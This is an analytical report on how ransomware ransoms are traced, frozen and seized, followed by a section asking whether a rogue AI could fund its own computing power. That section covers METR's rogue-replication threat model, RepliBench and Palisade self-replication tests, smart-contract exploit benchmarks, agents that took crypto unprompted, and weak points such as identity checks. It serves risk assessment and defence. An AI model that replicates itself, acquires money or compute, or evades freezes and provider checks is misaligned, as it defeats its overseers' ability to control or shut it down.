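The Justice Department credited Colonial's early report, which gave agents a starting address on the day of the payment. The payment would still have been traceable on the ledger if Colonial had reported later, but the coins might have moved on by then. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said companies that report quickly may get similar help but cannot count on it.

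### How long gangs hold the money

Two academic studies measured how soon gangs move their ransoms. Both are now historical, since the data end in August 2017 and December 2021.

Huang and colleagues had few real victims whose payments they could trace, so they made small payments themselves. They ran samples of the ransomware families Cerber and Locky on test machines, collected the payment addresses from the ransom notes, and sent 0.001 bitcoin to each of 60 addresses. When a gang later spent that money in the same transaction as coins from other addresses, they could infer that the gang controlled those addresses too, because normally only someone with all the keys can make such a transaction. One test payment would have been enough to find the whole Locky cluster of 7,093 addresses. The method fails if the gang doesn't spend the test payment, as happened with a gang called Sage.

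In *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis relied on public datasets and on reports that people submitted to their website, Ransomwhere.

| | Huang and colleagues | Oosthoek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Likely ransom payments | 19,750 | 13,497 |
| Total value | $16.3m | $101.3m |
| Ransomware families | 5 | 87 |
| Start of the delay | First receipt | First receipt |
| End of the delay | Money leaves the gang's known addresses | Last transfer out of the payment address |
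| Result | Median of 1.6 days for Locky, 5.3 for Cerber, 79.8 for WannaCry | Typically minutes to hours for ransomware as a service, longer for other gangs |

Neither study measures how long a gang takes to get spendable money. Huang and colleagues describe an outflow as the start of a process that might end in cash.

Two studies include the Locky ransomware. One found that its money stayed with the gang for a median of 1.6 days, while the other found that money paid to gangs of its kind typically left the payment address within hours. These findings can both be true if the gang quickly collected its ransoms from the payment addresses and then kept the pooled coins for a day or two.

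Locky also distorts the second study. This strain, active mainly in 2016 and 2017, accounted for more than 95% of the payment addresses that Oosthoek and colleagues classed as ransomware as a service, but only $8.1 million of the $95.7 million paid to those addresses. The "minutes to hours" finding therefore mostly describes many small Locky ransoms, and is much weaker evidence about later multimillion-dollar payments.

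The contrast with simpler gangs, which write and spread their own malware, is also partly an artefact. Those gangs often reuse an address, in one case for 697 payments. The measured delay then runs from the first victim's payment to the last transfer out, which could be months even if the gang forwarded every ransom within an hour. Oosthoek and colleagues suggest that police have a better chance of recovering money from the simpler gangs. Their stronger evidence is that the service gangs mostly sent the money first to mixers and exchanges that OFAC had sanctioned, while the simpler gangs made more use of ordinary exchanges, which know more about their customers.

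An exchange can freeze such deposits, as the surveys of hacks showed, but only if its owner is willing. Locky sent $3.2 million, 41% of its outflows, to the Russian exchange BTC-e. Oosthoek and colleagues cite French court documents that linked BTC-e's owner to the development of Locky, although the conviction was for laundering ransomware money. A freeze request to BTC-e would have been pointless, however quickly it was sent. After the authorities seized the exchange, its records became potentially useful for identifying who had been paid.

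Oosthoek and colleagues conclude that intercepting a ransom is difficult unless the police are involved at the moment of payment. The Colonial case partly fits this conclusion. The FBI had the address on the day of the payment, but the seizure came a month later, long after a typical gang would have emptied it. Early involvement helps investigators follow the coins and find whoever holds the key, even when nobody can stop the first transfer.

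By 2025, ransomware gangs were cashing out in different ways. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) examined the main laundering channels of the ten largest ransomware strains and found them distinctive enough to help investigators tell the gangs apart. Closing one exchange would therefore hurt some gangs badly but barely affect others.

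### Other seizures

In May 2022, the FBI sought a sealed warrant for about half a million dollars linked to North Korean ransomware. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes and Forfeits Approximately $500,000 from North Korean Ransomware Actors* says the money included ransoms from health care providers in Kansas and Colorado, and that both payments would go back to the victims. This is closer to a recovery than what the Colonial announcement described. The department again thanked a victim for reporting quickly.

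In a larger seizure, the US Department of Justice obtained warrants for more than $2.8 million in cryptocurrency, $70,000 in cash and a luxury vehicle in the case of Ianis Antropenko, whom prosecutors accuse of using Zeppelin ransomware to attack victims. All the cryptocurrency came from one wallet that Antropenko controlled. In a case like this, the delay between payment and seizure depends mostly on how long it takes to identify a suspect, so tracing payments on the ledger faster helps only if it leads to that identification.

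These cases may make early reporting look more effective than it is. Prosecutors announce seizures, but they have little reason to announce that a trace ended in a mixer. Suppose 50 victims report on the day they pay and the FBI seizes the money in two of those cases. The public hears only about those two, so early reporting seems to work every time, when the true rate is 4%. Sealed warrants hide some successes for a while, but probably not enough to cancel this bias. The FBI could give victims a much better idea of their chances by publishing how many ransoms victims report within a day and how much of that money it seizes.

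Many recent police operations targeted the tools of ransomware rather than the money. In May 2025, Operation Endgame, an international action against the malware that gangs use to enter networks, led to arrests and the seizure of servers. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that US authorities announced in November 2026 that they had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. They blamed it for ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims. An operation like this can spare a victim the whole loss by preventing a ransom, but it leaves no seized sum to count.

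### How much victims pay

Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than its current figure of $892 million for 2024. But it keeps finding more payments after each year ends. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and that Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 is 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024. The apparent fall of $72 million is also smaller than a single payment that Chainalysis had mentioned in its expectations for 2024, $75 million to a gang called Dark Angels.

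The fall in 2024 is more convincing. Chainalysis first estimated 2023 payments at $1.1 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. TechTarget covered the company's later finding that payments fell by 35% in 2024, which implies that it had raised its 2023 total to about $1.25 billion. With the 2024 total at $892 million, the fall from that higher figure is still about 29%. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) gives separate figures from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, based on reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. These show that payments fell by a third to $734 million, while the number of incidents fell by only 2%.

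Estimates of the typical ransomware payment vary widely by source. Chainalysis' median for 2025 was about $60,000, nearly five times the figure for 2024. Coveware reports $400,000 for the cases it handled in the third quarter of 2026, and Sophos (2026), a security company, reports $769,000 from its survey of organisations. Firms that hire specialists or answer security surveys are probably larger than the average victim whose payment is recorded on the blockchain.

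### Why victims are paying less

More ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the share of ransoms paid at 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024, and Chainalysis puts it at 28% for 2025, a record low. The way victims are counted may explain part of the abrupt drop in 2025. That year's estimate reflects a 50% rise in the victims that gangs claimed on their websites, but the response company Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied other gangs' lists. Coveware's own cases don't have that problem, and nearly 80% of them still ended without a payment in the third quarter of 2026.

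Victims who refuse to pay a ransom do so mostly for practical reasons that have little to do with whether the payment could be frozen. A company with good backups can restore its files itself. If the attackers threaten only to publish stolen data, the company would be paying for a promise to delete it, which it can't verify, and it usually has to notify regulators anyway.

Police action may well have caused the fall in ransomware payments in 2024, when the number of attacks hardly changed. FinCEN says US and UK operations against two gangs may have contributed. Chainalysis, which had expected a record year until payments declined in the second half, also gives the police much of the credit. The timing suggests a link, but any money seized is only part of the effect, because the same operations can also take down a gang's servers, scare off its affiliates and make victims doubt that it will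 keep its word.

The effect seems harder to repeat now that the market is split among many groups. Chainalysis cites a count of 85 active extortion groups, and in the latest quarter covered by Coveware, no group had more than 6% of the cases. Corsin Camichel, who runs the tracking site eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that disrupting one group no longer guarantees a meaningful effect on the whole ransomware business.

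Sanctions may work better against ransomware payments than they did against Tornado Cash or Garantex, because the law binds the payer. A gang in Russia can ignore OFAC, but an American company that knowingly pays a listed gang is breaking US law, and its lawyers and insurers will warn it before it pays. Chainalysis lists regulatory scrutiny among the reasons for fewer payments but groups it with better incident response, so the effect of sanctions alone is unclear.

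Seizures probably explain the least. The yearly totals count what victims send, so a ransom that the FBI later seizes stays in the total. Seizures could lower the total only by discouraging future attacks, and the sums look too small for that. Seizing even 1% of the 2025 payments would mean recovering $8.2 million, about three times the amount seized in the Zeppelin case. By comparison, the affiliate in the Colonial case had been willing to give DarkSide 15%. Costs are also low. Chainalysis estimates that brokers who sell access to hacked networks received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs took in. A gang with such margins could lose much more to the police and still make a profit, although an affiliate who expects to lose an entire ransom or be arrested might still be deterred.

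The totals therefore cannot isolate the effect of freezing, because refusals to pay, police operations and sanctions changed over the same years. Freezing also mainly affects how much of a ransom the gang can spend, which the totals don't measure. A better test would compare gangs that had just lost money at an exchange with similar gangs that had not, and check whether the first group paid more to launder its next ransoms or waited longer to cash out. Chainalysis' method of telling gangs apart by their laundering channels could make this comparison possible.

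## Could a rogue AI keep paying for computing power?

A rogue AI, as used here, is an AI system that runs outside anyone's control and must rent computers to keep running. Hackers and ransomware gangs want money to spend on themselves, but a rogue AI would need it to operate at all. If issuers, exchanges and governing bodies could reliably freeze its funds, it would stop running once it couldn't pay the rent. The public record of freezes concerns people, so we can only infer how it applies to an AI. Researchers have measured some of the abilities a rogue AI would need, mostly in simplified tests.

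### METR's threat model

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI systems could acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. In this scenario, an AI obtains a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs them on rented computers. It then earns or steals money to pay for more computers for more copies.

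A rogue AI can keep paying for computing power only if a copy brings in more money than it costs to run. Freezing a copy's cryptocurrency takes away money it already has but doesn't affect its ability to get more.

In late 2025, METR judged that AI systems were very unlikely to become capable of rogue replication within six months. It based this on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. An aggressive extrapolation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR believed most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too short for rogue replication.

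That reassurance no longer holds, because METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This doesn't mean rogue replication is now possible, because METR never said 20 hours would be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the threshold at weeks. If that means two working weeks, or 80 hours, models would reach it in under six months at the current rate.

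METR also noted that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, a problem that longer time horizons don't remove. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A rogue AI would have to run something like a business while fraud teams and police tried to stop it.

### What tests have measured

RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled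 to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

The tests are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A rogue AI would also have to complete the steps in sequence. With a 60% chance at each of four steps and no retries, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Some of the published scores depend heavily on retries. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would score above 50%. Nine failures do little harm in a coding exercise, but a bank that has turned down nine applications is likely to look harder at the tenth.

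Air and colleagues, from Palisade Research, tested the later steps in one continuous run. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model anyone can download, succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own. In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt.

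Each target server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers had supplied the chips that the copies needed. Even so, the later steps look less difficult than they did in 2025. The experiment also points to a limit on freezing, because an AI that runs on a machine it has broken into pays no rent that could be blocked.

The best evidence about obtaining money comes from smart contracts. A flaw in one can let an attacker take money directly, so Anthropic uses them to measure an AI's hacking ability in dollars. Its benchmark, SCONE-bench, gives an agent a contract in simulation and counts how much the agent steals. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 contracts, counting the best of eight attempts at each. The next best model took about $20 million. Simulated revenue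 had been doubling every 0.7 months among Anthropic's recent models.

Real attackers had already robbed all 12 contracts, so each was known to have a flaw. In an earlier experiment, agents had to search 2,849 new contracts for flaws and found two that were previously unknown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned a simulated $3,694 at a cost of about $3,476, a profit of $218.

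At the rental prices given below, $35 million would pay for eight AI chips for about 180 years, and $218 would pay for them for ten hours. Much of that gap arises because finding a flawed contract is harder than attacking one already known to be flawed. Mythos Preview is also a much stronger model than GPT-5 and would presumably find more in a new search. But human thieves, security firms and other AI agents look for the same flaws, and only the first to reach a flaw can profit from it.

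The simulations also end once the agent has the money, so they do not test whether it could convert the proceeds, find a company willing to rent it computers and keep the account open.

The institute had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested did attempt it, but the researchers had put them under operational pressure and given them access to a cluster of machines. How often models try to replicate probably depends on how much pressure and opportunity they have.

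Agents have sometimes taken resources without being told to. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, mention an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that surprised its developers by mining cryptocurrency on its own initiative. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that took worthless tokens that exist only for testing software. Neither agent is known to have been trying to pay for its own survival.

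AI companies now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. The companies therefore have less reason to measure it, while the older measurements are going out of date.

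### What computing power costs

The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, is a common benchmark for rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November.

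The table shows how long $60,000 would last. That is close to the median balance at the time of a freeze, which Bitquery puts at $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $60,000 | Time for eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | 21,900 | 114 days |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | 17,000 | 89 days |
| B200 | $9.52 | 6,300 | 33 days |
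| B300 | $10.85 | 5,500 | 29 days |

Eight H100s at the lower price cost $526 a day, or about $192,000 a year. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiment needed two, and $60,000 would rent those for 15 months. A leading model may need many more. If its weights took up 5 terabytes, it would need about 64 H100s just to hold them in memory, and $60,000 would last two weeks.

These sums are small compared with a large theft. If a rogue AI stole as much as the Drift attackers did and defenders froze 99% of it, a far larger share than they caught in any of the large cases, the remaining 1% would still pay for eight H100s for almost 15 years.

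### Applying the freeze record

If an AI steals money, the victim can raise the alarm. Defenders then face the same problem as with a human thief, which depends mainly on the coin. If the AI held $60,000 in USDT at one address and spent it only on renting eight H100s, it would use about $3,700 in the first week. A freeze after a month would still catch nearly three quarters of the money, so even Tether's usual response would be fast enough.

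But an AI that could plan a theft would probably switch to native coins, as the Bitget attacker did. Swapping coins seems no harder for software than for people, though this is an inference, since the smart-contract tests did not cover it.

Money that a rogue AI earns honestly is harder to freeze because there is no victim to report it, only a customer satisfied with a translation or a piece of code. The payment looks ordinary on the ledger, and most of what leads to a freeze, such as a theft report, a police request or a sanctions listing, would be missing. The developer might know that a model had escaped but not which addresses it used. Response time could then be measured only from when someone linked an address to the AI, which might never happen.

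Renting eight H100s costs about $22 an hour, so an AI would need to earn that much around the clock to keep them running. Two would cost $5.48 an hour, which is less than the US federal minimum wage. Models can already do work that people pay much more for.

However, a legal company can rent the same chips, run a similar model and offer customers a contract and someone to complain to. Competition should push prices down towards the cost of computing, leaving a rogue AI little or no profit. This applies most clearly if the rogue AI is a model that anyone can download. If it is a stolen copy of a model better than anything on the market, it could charge more, at least until competitors caught up.

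The few AI agents known to have held cryptocurrency have a mixed record with it. Marino and Juels describe one, Terminal of Truths, whose promotion of a token raised the value of its holdings to more than $1 million on paper, though a sale might have brought in a very different amount. Another agent meant to send someone a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000, enough to rent eight H100s for more than two years. A third lost $100,000 in ether to an attacker who fed it malicious commands. The absence of a bank that could reverse these payments protects a rogue AI's money from the authorities, but it would also make the AI's own mistakes permanent.

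### Where a rogue AI would be exposed

Unlike a thief, who can leave stolen bitcoin untouched for a year, a rogue AI has to keep paying for computing power, and each payment goes to a company that can refuse it. Marino and Juels argue that governments can exert control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services. Computing power is one such service. If the seller wants dollars, the AI also has to go through an exchange or a payment company, which can refuse it too.

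Marino and Juels mention x402, a new standard that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins. If sellers of computing power came to prefer such payments, a rogue AI would regularly have to hold a coin that its issuer can freeze.

The company renting out the computers has the most direct control, because it can ask who the customer is and switch off the machines, whatever coin the customer paid with. The evidence on whether models can get past identity checks is mixed. RepliBench includes these checks among its tasks, and models did well at the stage of obtaining money and computing power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists them among the main obstacles models still could not overcome. The simplified tests may explain the difference, since a real company can ask follow-up questions and share information with other companies.

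Cutting off a rogue AI at one provider may not stop it, because it could try many others. EconoTimes found 34 providers advertising H100s in a single week. In the Palisade experiment, the AI took less than three hours to spread to three more machines. If a real system could move between providers that quickly, they would have to warn one another within hours. Exchanges have struggled to share warnings that fast about stolen coins, even though anyone can see the coins on a public ledger. A list of suspect customers would be harder to share, for good privacy reasons.

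Some agents would depend on fewer companies. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a commercial model for all their thinking. Such an agent can copy itself very easily because it has no weights to move, but every copy needs access to someone else's model. In the discussion of the post, its author called the few providers of sufficiently strong models a powerful point of intervention, and put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%. Those providers become less able to stop such agents as downloadable models improve. The UK AI Security Institute put downloadable models four to eight months behind the leading commercial ones in late 2025.

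Running on many machines would also give a rogue AI away. Ten thousand machines with eight H100s each would cost $1.9 billion a year, more than twice what Chainalysis counted in ransomware payments in 2025. All of that year's ransoms would have paid for about 4,300 machines for a year. Each machine can run several copies, so there could be many more copies than machines, but someone would still have to rent out tens of thousands of scarce chips and collect the money. The FBI would investigate thefts on that scale. If the AI earned the money honestly instead, it would be a sizeable business, and competitors, customers and tax authorities would take an interest in it.

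A single rogue AI with modest needs is therefore much harder to cut off from funds than a large population of them. It could also do less damage, although that depends on its goal, and even one copy of a model that is very good at hacking might be dangerous.

Defenders can also use AI. Global Ledger estimates that the industry takes one to two weeks to label a thief's addresses. Much of that work is matching patterns in public data, which AI should be able to speed up, though it is unclear how much it has done so. AI would help less with verifying a police request or deciding whether to freeze someone's money, because those delays come from people and legal procedure. Faster tracing also helps only once someone has a reason to start tracing.

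### The comparison with North Korean thieves

North Korean hackers are the obvious precedent, since they have repeatedly kept billions of dollars out of the authorities' reach. Their record is good evidence that nobody could freeze most of the native coins they took, but much weaker evidence that an AI could spend such coins.

The hackers rely on brokers and laundering networks for that, and they work for a state that will not arrest them or hand them over. A rogue AI would have neither advantage. It would run on computers in a data centre in some country, and if the authorities there identified its machines, they could have them switched off the same day.

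In other ways the AI would have an easier time. It would need hundreds of dollars a day, not billions in total, and it would not need cash if a seller accepted cryptocurrency. The Binance thieves faced price swings and 12% losses because they sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth at once, but selling $526 worth a day would hardly affect the market.

The Binance thieves' use of the exchange's internal AI tool shows at most that AI can help people who already have a way to launder money. A rogue AI would have to find such people itself. Marino and Juels list attracting human collaborators among the dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency, and an accomplice with a bank account and a legal identity would make up for much of what the AI lacks. But the police could identify and arrest the accomplice, who might also decide to report the AI. An accomplice who held the secret keys or paid the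 hosting bill could also cut the AI off, so the AI would no longer be entirely outside anyone's control.
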